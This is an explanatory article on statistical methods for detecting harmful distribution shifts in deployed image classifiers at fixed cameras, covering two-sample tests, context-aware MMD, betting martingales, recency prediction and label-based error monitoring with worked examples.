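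Detection generally improved with window size, but some tests needed far fewer images than others. The Cramér–von Mises test, which resembles the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test but adds up the gaps between the two curves instead of taking only the largest, detected the shift at consistently high rates even with 16 images. NannyML's test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares the two distributions' overlap, had a low detection rate with small windows but improved as they grew. The ranking varied because the same test could behave differently with another classifier or image collection. The detection rates cover only shifted windows, so a high rate could partly reflect a tendency to raise false alarms.

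These shifts are between datasets from different places and cameras, rather than between seasons at one site. A change of dataset is also complete from the first image, whereas autumn is gradual. The results are therefore better evidence of how the tests behave with few images than of how quickly they would detect winter.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, and Alibi-Detect's MMD test was faster still because it used a graphics processor. Almansour and Tonguz did not count the time needed to collect the images, which depends on the camera. At a camera trap, where 16 images take more than two days to arrive, collection accounts for nearly all of the delay.

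They also tried methods that score each image on its own rather than a window of images. These took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image but were poor at telling old images from new ones. With the threshold set for a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate was between 83 and 88%, far too high to use them as an alarm on individual images.

The delay in detecting a change also depends on where in a batch the change occurs. Suppose a camera trap's images are tested in separate batches of 100, and snow falls after the first 90 images of a batch. Only the last ten will show snow. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, shifts that affected a tenth of 100 images were detected 25% of the time. If the test misses the snow, the next test comes 15 days later, so the alarm comes 16.5 days after the snowfall at the earliest, when the snow may already have melted.

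A sliding window drops its oldest image whenever a new one arrives, so there is no wait for the next batch. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) measured the time to an alarm for an image classifier and found that short windows were better for abrupt changes and long ones for gradual changes. At a fixed camera, a short window therefore suits the abrupt switch to infrared, and a long one suits gradual leaf fall. An operator who expects both could run two windows, but would get more false alarms.

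### Why 100 video frames are not 100 images

A video camera running at 25 frames a second delivers 100 images in four seconds, but this doesn't remove the need to wait, because all of the tests above assume independent images and successive frames show almost the same scene. If a lorry with bright headlights fills the view for four seconds, the test counts it as 100 separate pieces of evidence that the images have changed.

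A simple model shows how little 100 frames may be worth. If the brightness of successive frames has a correlation of $\rho$, and the correlation keeps shrinking by the same factor with each further frame, then $n$ frames determine the average brightness about as well as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent images. With $\rho = 0.9$, 100 frames are worth about five images, and neighbouring frames of a quiet street are probably more alike than that. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated images as an open question.

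Keeping only one frame a minute reduces the number of near-identical video frames, but collecting 100 images then takes an hour and forty minutes. That is longer than dusk lasts, so the batch mixes day and night images. A video camera therefore also needs time to collect enough images for the test, though hours rather than weeks. Camera traps have a milder problem with near-identical images, because one animal often triggers several pictures in a row.

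Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A program that tests every four seconds runs 21,600 tests a day. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the program would raise more than a thousand false alarms a day, though they would come in clusters if the frames are correlated. At the same rate, a camera trap that tests every 15 days would raise about one false alarm a year. Alarms designed to update after every image have to control the false alarm rate over the whole run.

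### A reference for a scene that changes every day

Two-sample tests flag any difference from the reference set as a possible fault, but large differences are normal for a fixed outdoor camera. If the reference set contains only noon images, the test raises an alarm every evening. The alarm is statistically correct but useless, and the operator will soon learn to ignore it.

Pooling training images from the whole year does not stop the alarms, because each batch being tested covers only part of the year. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* that a batch of night images differs from a training set containing both day and night, so the alarms continue through the night. They add that a common response is to make the test less sensitive, which also makes it worse at detecting the changes that matter.

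A year-round reference set can make faults harder to detect, and how much harder depends on the cycle. Suppose that half of the reference images show bright snow and half show darker grass, and that the program runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on brightness. A normal July batch contains only dark images and a normal January batch only bright ones, so the test statistic $Z$ is 0.5 in both months. The operator has to set the threshold above 0.5 to avoid false alarms. If fog inside the lens then makes the July images as bright as the snow images, $Z$ is still 0.5, and the test doesn't raise an alarm.

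A failed infrared lamp on a camera can go unnoticed. The camera then takes black images at night, but many normal night images are nearly black too, because the lamp lights only what is close. The model's outputs may not reveal the failure either, because the model classifies a black image as containing no animal.

### References matched by hour and season

A better approach is to test each batch against earlier images from the same season and time of day, such as a January night against earlier January nights. White images in July then stand out immediately, because no July reference image is white.

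Testing each combination of season and time of day separately requires many images. Dividing the year into 12 months and the day into 24 hours gives 288 combinations. A camera trap that records 200 images a month collects 2,400 a year, or about eight per combination. Using four seasons and four parts of the day gives 16 combinations with about 150 images each, which is enough for a usable test. But these groups are so broad that "autumn evening" includes both September, when trees still have leaves, and November, when they are bare.

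Matching images by the sun's height instead of the time of day would make better use of them. At 6 pm, a camera in northern Europe records daylight in June and darkness in December, but a sun ten degrees above the horizon gives roughly similar light in both months. The program can compute the sun's height from the date, the time and the camera's position. It also has to account for the season, since a low sun over snow looks different from one over grass.

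A rolling reference contains only the most recent images, so it needs much less history and adjusts to the season automatically. But it can also adjust to a fault. If spray paint covers the lens and the program keeps updating the reference set, images obscured by paint soon fill the set and the test treats them as normal.

Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, describe a monitor for surveillance cameras that compares each frame's average brightness and fine contrast with those of a reference set of recent frames. A frame that raises an alarm never enters the reference set, so a covered lens keeps looking abnormal for as long as it stays covered. When the camera reports that it is switching between day and night mode, the monitor suppresses the alarm for a sudden change of brightness.

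Both rules can miss a failing lamp. A lamp that dims slowly with age may never change enough between frames to raise an alarm, so its darker images enter the reference set and later images are compared against a darker standard. A lamp that fails to come on at dusk changes the brightness just when the monitor is suppressing alarms for that change. In one audit, Ma and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video. That is encouraging, but the video was short. If false alarms occurred once every three hours on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

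### Tests that take the context into account

Cobb and Van Looveren developed a test that treats time as a continuous quantity, which is less crude than dividing images into fixed groups. They use "context" to mean anything the operator expects to change, such as the hour, season or weather. The test checks whether images from the same context have changed. In their illustration, a batch of night images may contain only wolves and owls without raising an alarm, but a daytime batch should not contain any owls.

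Let $S$ be the reduced image and $c$ its context. The quantity that the test estimates is

$$T = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{new}}\left[\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P_{\text{ref}}(S\,|\,c),\; P_{\text{new}}(S\,|\,c)\big)\right]$$

The average covers only contexts that occur in the new images, so a batch from January nights need not be compared with images from July. To estimate $T$, the program sets aside a quarter of the new images and uses only their contexts. For each of these contexts, it computes an MMD from the remaining images, giving more weight to those with similar contexts. For example, an image from 2 am gets a large weight in the comparison for 3 am and almost none in the comparison for noon.

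The p-value must also account for context, such as the hour when an image was taken. An ordinary test shuffles the "old" and "new" labels freely among the images, which would label some noon images "new" even when every new image was taken at night. Cobb and Van Looveren instead estimate the probability that an image from each context is new, and use it to reassign the labels. The shuffled groups then keep roughly the same mix of hours as the real ones.

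One experiment checked for false alarms using simulated data in which the new contexts covered a narrower range than the reference contexts but nothing else had changed. A reliable test should then give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Departure from an even spread was scored from 0 to 1, and a perfect test would usually score between 0.046 and 0.146. When the range of contexts shrank to half its width, ordinary maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) scored 0.96. Nearly all of its p-values were close to zero, so it would have raised an alarm in almost every run. The context-aware test scored 0.09, which is within the range expected of a perfect test.

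Running ordinary MMD on reference images selected to match the new images' mix of contexts scored 0.16 in the same setting, which is slightly too high but far better than without matching. Matched references may therefore be good enough for a single context such as the hour. The context-aware test did better when the new images came from two separate ranges of context and only one had changed, as when a camera's night images change but its day images do not. It compares night with night and day with day, whereas ordinary MMD also compares night with day, which adds noise. With photographs and a six-dimensional context, the matched references became unreliable while the context-aware test remained reliable. Cobb and Van Looveren did not test it on a real camera across a day or a year, so its performance there is still unknown.

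The test does not flag changes that the context explains, so the choice of context determines what it can miss. If an operator uses measured brightness as the context, the test compares the black frames from a failed lamp with other black frames and misses the fault. The date and the height of the sun are safer because a camera fault cannot alter them. Weather is useful if the data come from a weather station, but a program that infers snow from the images will also mistake a fogged lens for snow.

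Software defaults can introduce a smaller mistake. Seldon's *Context-Aware Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the manual for a free implementation of the test, lists a bell-shaped kernel as the default measure of similarity between contexts. If the time of day is entered as a plain number, this kernel treats 23:50 and 00:10 as almost a day apart. The operator can avoid this by entering each time of day, and each date, as a point on a circle.

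The test also needs reference images from every context in which it will run. Formally, for each context $c$ among the new images, the probability that an image from that context is new must satisfy

$$0 < P(\text{new}\,|\,c) < 1$$

If a camera has never recorded a December, the probability that a December image is new is 1, and the program has nothing to compare it with. A few days of images cover all the hours, but covering all the seasons takes a year, and many cameras have shorter records. Jeon and colleagues accepted camera traps with six months of records, which can include a summer but no winter.

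Even a full year of reference images includes only one winter. If that winter was mild, the next heavy snowfall will raise an alarm, and the test can't distinguish a fault from ordinary January weather that the reference set lacks. Several years of images would help, provided nobody has moved or replaced the camera in that time. A test matched by season has no winter reference during a new camera's first winter, when its model is most likely to receive unfamiliar images.

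## Running alarms, and whether they sound before failure

Frequent two-sample tests produce many false alarms. Even with one test an hour and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the probability of at least one false alarm in a day is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%, if the tests are independent. A Bonferroni correction across a year's 8,760 hourly tests would keep the probability of any false alarm that year to at most 5%, but a p-value would have to fall below about 0.000006 to raise an alarm, and the guarantee would not extend beyond that year.

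A running alarm updates a single measure of evidence after every image. It limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the camera runs.

### Betting that something has changed

The guarantee assumes that the sequence of images is exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same images is equally probable, as with cards from a well-shuffled pack. Independent images from an unchanging distribution meet this condition. If snow falls halfway through the sequence, all the white images come at the end, which would be very unlikely if the order were random.

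Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets, image by image, that the sequence is not exchangeable. Let $M_n$ be the gambler's wealth after $n$ images. The bets are fair if, whenever the sequence is exchangeable, the expected wealth after the next image equals the present wealth:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{n+1}\,|\,M_1,\dots,M_n] = M_n$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. If it starts at 1 and never becomes negative, then for any threshold $C$

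$$P(M_n \text{ ever reaches } C) \le \frac{1}{C}$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches $C$. Fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above 1, but it would exceed 1 if the probability of reaching $C$ were greater than $1/C$. With a threshold of 100, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1% over the whole run.

### Conformal martingales

Vladimir Vovk and two colleagues turned this idea into a practical test in 2003. Their method, the conformal martingale, first gives each image a score for how strange it is, such as its distance from the most similar earlier image. It then compares the newest score $s_n$ with all the scores so far:

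$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s_n\} + u\,\#\{i : s_i = s_n\}}{n}$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A small $p_n$ means few earlier images were stranger than the new one. If the sequence is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The gambler bets on the next p-value. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets that multiply the wealth by $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$, where $p$ is that p-value and $\epsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1. With $\epsilon = -1$, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. No bet can multiply the wealth by more than 1.5, so an alarm set at a wealth of 100 takes at least 12 images.

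In the original method, every new image joins the comparison set, so the set can adjust to a shift, as a rolling reference does. A fixed reference set prevents this, but if it happens to contain too few dark images, every later dark image looks unusual for the same reason. The p-values are then no longer independent, and the usual proof of the bound fails. Kuang and Xia (2026) set out to solve this problem in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*.

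Kuang and Xia worked out how probable each new rank is, given the earlier ones, and adjusted the bets accordingly. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with strong artificial corruptions, such as noise and fog. With 20 reference images, it had detected the change in 80% of trials after 28 new images, while the standard conformal martingale needed 176. With 50 reference images, their method needed 20 new images and the standard one needed 40. They also proved that a small reference set generally leaves some risk of missing a shift, however many new images arrive. A camera with only a few stored winter images would run this risk.

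Other recent versions can detect more kinds of change. *Betting on Moments* (2026) uses curved betting functions, so the wealth can also grow when the spread of the p-values changes but their average doesn't. The weighted martingales in *WATCH* adapt to mild changes in the images and raise an alarm when a change is too severe to adapt to. Ordinary conformal martingales don't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In simulations from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), most of them missed a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%.

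### Guessing which of two images is newer

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, replaced the strangeness score with a small neural network. They designed the method for robots that repeat a task, and they take one image from each repetition, or episode. It works as follows:

1. The program divides the stored images into an older set, a more recent set and a held-back set.
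2. It trains the network on pairs with one older and one more recent image, in random order, to predict which is newer.
3. When a new image arrives, the program pairs it with a random held-back image, and the network predicts which of the two is newer.
4. The program updates $M$, adds the new image to the more recent set, trains the network a little further and waits for the next image.

Nobody has to label the images, because their order supplies the labels. If nothing has changed, either image in a pair is equally likely to be the newer one, so the network is right half the time, however well it has been trained. If the images have changed, the network can learn the difference and be right more often.

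With $S_n$ correct guesses among the first $n$, the wealth is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

A correct guess multiplies $M$ by $2e/(1+e)$, or about 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by $2/(1+e)$, or about 0.54. These factors average 1, so the bet is fair if the guesses are no better than chance. Twelve correct guesses in a row bring $M$ to about 95, and the thirteenth brings it to about 140, past the threshold of 100. With one wrong guess, reaching the threshold takes at least 15 images. In the long run, $M$ grows only if more than 62% of the guesses are correct.

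The program may draw the same held-back image more than once, which raises Kuang and Xia's objection to reused reference images. The objection probably matters little in the main experiment, because chance differences in a set of 213 held-back images would rarely raise the share of correct guesses from 50% to 62%.

### A simulated runway at dusk

Luo and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator, using images from a camera on the outside of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained the monitor on images from 639 episodes between 8 am and 5 pm, then gave it images from 361 episodes between 5 pm and 10 pm, in time order. They repeated the experiment 100 times. For comparison, they ran a conformal martingale on the images themselves and another on features from a pretrained network.

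| Method | Mean steps to alarm | Trials without an alarm | Mean time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 | 5:12 pm |
| Conformal martingale on network features | 37.44 | 1 | 5:30 pm |
| Conformal martingale on images | 161.18 | 34 | 7:25 pm |

An alarm takes at least 13 steps, so the network must have been right almost every time from the start. In 300 further trials without a shift, recency prediction raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.67%, consistent with the guaranteed maximum of 1%.

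The appendix describes separate runs that show when the aircraft failed. In these runs, a neural network called TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and a controller steered by that estimate. TaxiNet was trained only on morning images, and the aircraft "consistently" failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20 pm. Recency prediction raised its alarm 68 minutes before that time, and the martingale on network features raised its alarm 50 minutes before. The martingale on images raised its alarm 65 minutes after.

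These lead times are probably too long. Luo and colleagues give the time after which the aircraft failed consistently, but not the time of its first failure. If it first left the runway at 5:40 pm, for example, recency prediction's lead time would be 28 minutes. TaxiNet may also have been less accurate in the afternoon than in the morning, but the failure runs began only at 5 pm, and the monitor treated afternoon images as normal.

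The monitor's images came from runs in which the aircraft steered by the simulator's exact position data. This was sensible, because otherwise the monitor could have detected that the aircraft had left the runway, but it meant that the alarm and the failure never occurred in the same run.

The alarm may also have responded to the time of day rather than to fading light. Luo and colleagues note that images from just after 5 pm look very similar to earlier ones. But the network had been trained to distinguish older images from more recent ones, roughly morning from afternoon, and every evening image was later than every held-back image. If the network could infer the time perfectly from shadows and the colour of the light, it would be right in about 89% of pairs for a run of images from 4 pm, because about 89% of the training episodes took place earlier. That is well above 62%, so $M$ would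 soon pass 100, even though the monitor's training set covers that hour. A run of ordinary mid-afternoon images would have been a useful check, but the trials without a shift used only morning images in random order.

The lead time also depends on how often episodes occur. The simulation supplied one about every 50 seconds, far more often than a single aircraft could taxi out. The alarm needs at least 13 images, and the consistent failures began at 6:20 pm, 80 minutes after the first evening image. If episodes had been more than about six minutes apart, the alarm could not have sounded before then.

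### A robot with a spoiled docking target

The other main experiment used a real camera on a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table. The robot had to steer by camera to a position 50 centimetres in front of a docking target. After each episode, Luo and colleagues added a white strip to the target to imitate paint chipping off a space station's docking port. Recency prediction raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure.

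This is better evidence of early warning than the runway test, because the failure happened at a definite time and the damage accumulated in small steps. Nine episodes of warning would be enough to stop the robot and clean the target. But this was a single run, and the lead time might be quite different in another. The shift also came from white strips rather than lighting.

Luo and colleagues also tested artificial weather on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the mean number of images before an alarm, counting only trials in which one sounded, with the share of missed shifts in brackets.

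| Change | Recency prediction | Conformal martingale on images | Conformal martingale on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 21.0 (0%) | 272.8 (81%) | 391.6 (93%) |
| Fog | 24.5 (0%) | 27.8 (0%) | 214.6 (6%) |
| Frost | 22.2 (0%) | 55.4 (0%) | 189.0 (0%) |
| Snow | 24.2 (0%) | 269.6 (48%) | 181.0 (0%) |
| JPEG compression | 312.6 (0%) | no mean given (99%) | 117.1 (0%) |

Recency prediction quickly detected all four changes that resemble weather or lighting, but it was slow to detect JPEG compression, which is hard to see in such small pictures. Each change was at full strength from the first altered image, so the figures measure how quickly the method reacts to a sudden change, such as snowfall, better than how quickly it reacts to a gradual one, such as the onset of autumn.

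### A later test with several alarms

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extended the same group's method by running several martingales at once to identify the cause of a shift. A monitor trained on features that vary with brightness raised an alarm roughly 18 images after a brightness change, and was the first to do so in 89% of trials. It raised no alarm when they added noise to the images or moved the aircraft to another airport.

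They also simulated a long period of use in which shifts occurred at random, on average every 100 steps. With full maintenance every 100 steps, the aircraft crashed 5.6 times on average. Maintenance every 50 steps reduced this to 3.8, and repairs prompted by the alarms prevented all crashes. However, this test favours alarms over schedules because the shifts came at unpredictable times. Dusk comes at a known time, so a schedule can match it exactly.

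Hindy and colleagues used the same flight simulator and laboratory robot as before. No one appears to have published a test of recency prediction on a fixed outdoor camera over real days or seasons.

### Changes after a long quiet period

In both main experiments, the shift began as soon as the monitor was in use. A real camera may run normally for months first, and the formula for $M$ makes a late change much harder to detect. While nothing changes, about half the guesses are correct, and each pair of one correct and one wrong guess reduces $M$ by about 21%. After 100 images without a shift, $M$ is typically about 0.000006, and later correct guesses have to make up this loss before an alarm can sound.

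| Quiet images before the change | Correct guesses in a row needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 329 |

Conformal martingales have the same weakness. Their detection delay can grow in proportion to the number of observations before the change, as *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026), the median delay of a version with a fixed reference set grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 observations.

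Both groups solve this by restarting the bets. This is like replacing one gambler who has a stake of 1 with 10,000 gamblers who have a stake of 0.0001 each, with a new gambler starting at each image. Their combined wealth still comes from fair bets, so the bound still holds. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing in the quiet period and needs to multiply the stake by a million to bring the total to 100. In recency prediction, 37 correct guesses in a row would be enough, whether the change came after 100 images or after 9,000.

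Liu and colleagues start new bets throughout the run and give later bets smaller shares, so they don't have to fix the number of gamblers in advance. On simulated data and artificially corrupted photographs, their method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 observations. Its delay still grows with the length of the period before the change, but only logarithmically, and they prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this growth.

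### What counts as a separate episode

The bound also requires the images to be independent. Luo and colleagues took one image at random from each taxiing sequence of about 30, because images from the same sequence are too alike to count as independent. Successive video frames violate this requirement, which two-sample tests share, and 13 of them could raise the alarm within a second.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms in forecasts of quantities such as traffic and electricity use, rather than in image recognition. In one simulation nothing changed, but successive forecasts covered overlapping periods, so their errors were correlated. This overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59. Using only forecasts for separate periods restored the false-alarm guarantee when the scoring rule stayed fixed.

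At a camera trap, each animal visit is a natural episode. If the camera takes 200 pictures a month and each visit produces three, 13 visits take about six days. A street camera has no obvious episodes. Its operator could use one noon picture a day, but the alarm would then need at least 13 days, and a week of rain would still make successive pictures alike.

These waiting times suit gradual changes such as leaf fall, provided the model keeps working for a week or two after the first images change. They are far too long for a camera's switch to infrared. Luo and colleagues point out that a fleet of robots can collect episodes in parallel, and a city with hundreds of cameras could do the same. Even then, at least 13 images must pass through the model before the alarm sounds, so the alarm will come too late if the model fails immediately after the switch.

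### Why ordinary dusk would set off the alarm every day

The bound limits alarms only while the images are exchangeable, and images from an outdoor camera are not, because evening follows afternoon every day. Like a two-sample test with daytime references, the martingale will raise an alarm at dusk, and again the next evening if the operator resets it each morning. Storing images from all 24 hours doesn't help here either, because the network can learn to recognise which part of the day the newest images come from.

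Resetting also weakens the guarantee, because the 1% limit applies to each run separately. A monitor that restarts every morning could raise three or four false alarms a year even if the images were exchangeable. An operator who can tolerate that may prefer to set the average run length, the mean number of images before a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain that a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. They also show that, for their own monitor, the probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ images is at most $m$ divided by the chosen average run length.

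Pairing each new image with a stored one from the same hour and season, as with the matched references for two-sample tests, could prevent the daily alarms. On an ordinary evening, the network would compare dusk with dusk and be right only half the time, so it would raise no alarm. It would still respond to departures from the usual cycle, such as a failed lamp or unusually early snow. It would no longer warn of nightfall, which matters if the model has never been trained on night images, but the operator can anticipate nightfall from a table of sunset times.

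## Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Most of the alarms described so far react to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A shift is harmful only if it raises the error rate above the tolerated level.

Medicine provides an example of a large change that did no harm. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, ran a tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals with unfamiliar scanners. Measured by maximum mean discrepancy, the images from both hospitals differed from the reference images about 25 times as much as batches of reference images normally differ from each other. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random healthy one, fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. On another distance measure, the hospital where the AUC rose had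 the larger shift.

### The same pictures with different labels

Without labels, no monitor can settle whether a change is harmful unless its operator assumes something about the world. Suppose a classifier labels every clear picture correctly and calls every blurred grey outline a deer. Of every 100 pictures, 24 show a clear deer, 28 show a clear reindeer and 48 show an outline. At least two situations would produce this mix:

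| Situation | Outlines that are deer | Outlines that are reindeer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reindeer have moved in and are active at night | 6 | 42 | 42% |
| Deer come at night and reindeer mostly by day | 42 | 6 | 6% |

If the outlines of the two species look alike, the pictures have exactly the same distribution in both situations. With a limit of 8%, only the first situation is harmful.

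A program that receives only the pictures and the model's answers has the same probability of raising an alarm in both situations. If its false alarm rate in the second situation is 5%, it will detect the harm in the first only 5% of the time. More pictures or a better statistical test won't help. The operator needs labels for some of the outlines, or an assumption that rules out one of the situations.

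### What it is reasonable to assume

Nightfall can plausibly be treated as a pure covariate shift, meaning that the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image does not. The exception is images that show only an animal's outline, because their most probable label depends on which species are active at night. Even where the assumption holds, it is not enough to determine how often the model is right about images unlike any it has been tested on.

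The operator also needs labelled night pictures from the past. Suppose these show an error rate of 12% at night, compared with 4% by day. If the share of night pictures rises from 30% to 70%, the expected error rate rises from 6.4% to

$$0.3 \times 4\% + 0.7 \times 12\% = 9.6\%$$

This calculation needs no new labels, but it assumes that the new night pictures resemble the old ones. If a camera has no labelled night pictures, the operator has no figure to use in place of the 12%.

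If a migration is a pure label shift, the operator can work out the new proportions of the species from the model's answers. Suppose that, on labelled pictures, the model answered "deer" for 90% of the deer and 20% of the reindeer. If it now answers "deer" for 34% of all pictures, the share of deer $d$ satisfies

$$0.9\,d + 0.2\,(1-d) = 0.34$$

so $d$ is 20%. The expected error rate is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20%, or 18%.

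The assumption of pure label shift can easily fail, because animals may arrive in their winter coats or at the same time as the snow. The calculation is also invalid if a species is missing from the training set. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, gives a similar example from medicine, where an epidemic makes a disease more common while mutations change its symptoms. They call pure covariate shift and pure label shift unverifiable assumptions, and argue that a monitor should measure errors directly.

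### Measuring errors with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor for operators who can obtain some correct labels, even if these arrive late. It starts with a labelled test set from before the model went into use, and calculates an upper bound $U$ on the original error rate. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate over the first $t$ of them. It raises an alarm when

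$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the operator tolerates. If the upper bound is wrong with a probability of at most $\delta_S$, and the lower bound is ever wrong with a probability of at most $\delta_T$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$.

The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, but only if the labelled pictures are independent and representative, which may be hard to achieve at night. If a biologist skips outlines that nobody can identify, the labelled pictures will be easier than the rest and the monitor will underestimate the error rate.

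In tests of three distortions on handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the picture consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested three levels of artificial fog on small colour photographs. Here the classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and an error meant that the set lacked the correct label. Only the thickest fog consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated five percentage points. Fog did less harm when they let the classifier give larger sets. Whether a change is harmful therefore depends partly on how people use the answers. For example, a biologist who can work with a shortlist of three species can tolerate more fog than one who needs a single name.

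### How long the labels take

Take a classifier whose original error rate was at most 5%, with a tolerance of three percentage points, so that the limit is 8%. One day its error rate jumps to 15%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple lower bound from $n$ labels:

$$L = \hat{R} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the measured error rate, and $\delta$ is 0.05 for a confidence of 95%. If $\hat{R}$ is 15%, the bound passes 8% when the square root falls below 0.07, which takes

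$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 0.07^2} \approx 306$$

labels. At 20 labels a day, that is about 15 days. The wait could well be longer, because the measured error rate will be below 15% about half the time.

Like a single two-sample test, this bound controls false alarms only for a single check, made at a time fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas also give a version of Hoeffding's bound that remains valid no matter when or how often it is checked. In this example, that version needs about 580 labels, or 29 days.

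Bounds that adapt to the variance of right-or-wrong answers can shorten the wait because they need fewer labels. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, but at an error rate of 15% the variance is only 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. The tightest such bound in their main simulations assumes that the error rate stays constant after the shift. They use a different bound for a rate that drifts, as it might during autumn.

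A camera trap that takes 200 pictures a month needs more than six weeks to yield 306 labels, even if someone labels every picture.

A long period without trouble delays the alarm further, because $L_t$ refers to the average error rate since monitoring began. If the model had an error rate of 5% over the first 1,000 labels, it takes another 429 labels at 15% before that average reaches 8%. Starting a new test with every label, and raising an alarm when any of these tests does, removes this delay. The average number of labels before a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$. To keep false alarms to an average of at most one a year at 20 labels a day, $\delta$ has to be 1/7,300. Even the fixed-time bound then needs 908 labels instead of 306.

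Such a monitor reacts to errors that the model has already made. In the example, the error rate passes the limit on the first day, so the lead time is about minus 15 days with the fixed-time bound and minus 29 days with the other. By the 306th label, the model has got about 46 of the labelled pictures and an unknown number of the unlabelled ones wrong.

Labels can confirm a large failure, but they are a poor source of early warning about a gradual one. The operator could set a lower limit for warnings, such as 6%, in the hope of an alarm before the error rate reaches 8%. But the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the limit. At an error rate of 7%, the fixed-time bound needs about 15,000 labels to show that the rate is above 6%. A bound that used the variance would still need thousands.

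### Adding labels made by another model

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Guangyi Zhang and three colleagues, describes a way to estimate a deployed model's error rate using labels from both a person and a second model, preferably a stronger one. The second model, which can label thousands of pictures a day, labels many pictures, and the person, who works more slowly, labels a few others. The method first measures the deployed model's error rate against the second model's labels, then uses the person's labels to correct for the second model's mistakes.

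Suppose that the deployed model disagrees with the second model on 12% of the pictures without true labels. On the pictures with true labels, its real error rate is 15%, but the second model's labels would put it at 10%. The second model's labels therefore make the error rate look five percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is 17%. In general,

$$\hat{R} = \eta\,\tilde{R}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\hat{R}_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\tilde{R}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

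where a tilde marks an error rate measured against the second model's labels. The weight $\eta$ determines how much these labels count. It is 1 in the example, and at 0 the program uses only the true labels. The program then calculates an upper and a lower bound and applies the same alarm rule as before.

The correction makes the estimate right on average no matter how inaccurate the second model is, so the false-alarm guarantee holds without any assumption about that model. However, the guarantee needs at least one true label at every step, and the labelled pictures must have the same distribution as the unlabelled ones.

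Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small photographs to which they added more and more noise, with one true label and 15 model-made labels at each step. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor with only true labels at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no true labels, raised no alarm during the experiment. At 20 true labels a day, the first two alarms would come eight and ten days after the error rate passed the limit. The model-made labels therefore save two days but require processing 300 extra pictures a day.

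The permitted probability of a false alarm was 25%, which is lenient, and a stricter setting would delay both alarms. Zhang and colleagues checked the false alarm rate on a language model answering questions, where it stayed below a target of 15% throughout. They don't report the same check for photographs.

The gain in speed depends on how accurate the second model's labels are. Suppose the deployed model's error rate is 15%, whether measured against the true labels or the second model's. With one true label per step, the variance of each step's estimate is 0.13. Perfect labels from the second model would reduce it to less than 0.01 with $\eta = 1$. If the second model's labels were unrelated to the deployed model's true errors, the variance would double to 0.26. In the language-model experiment, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at step 450 with the strongest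 second model and step 509 with the weakest.

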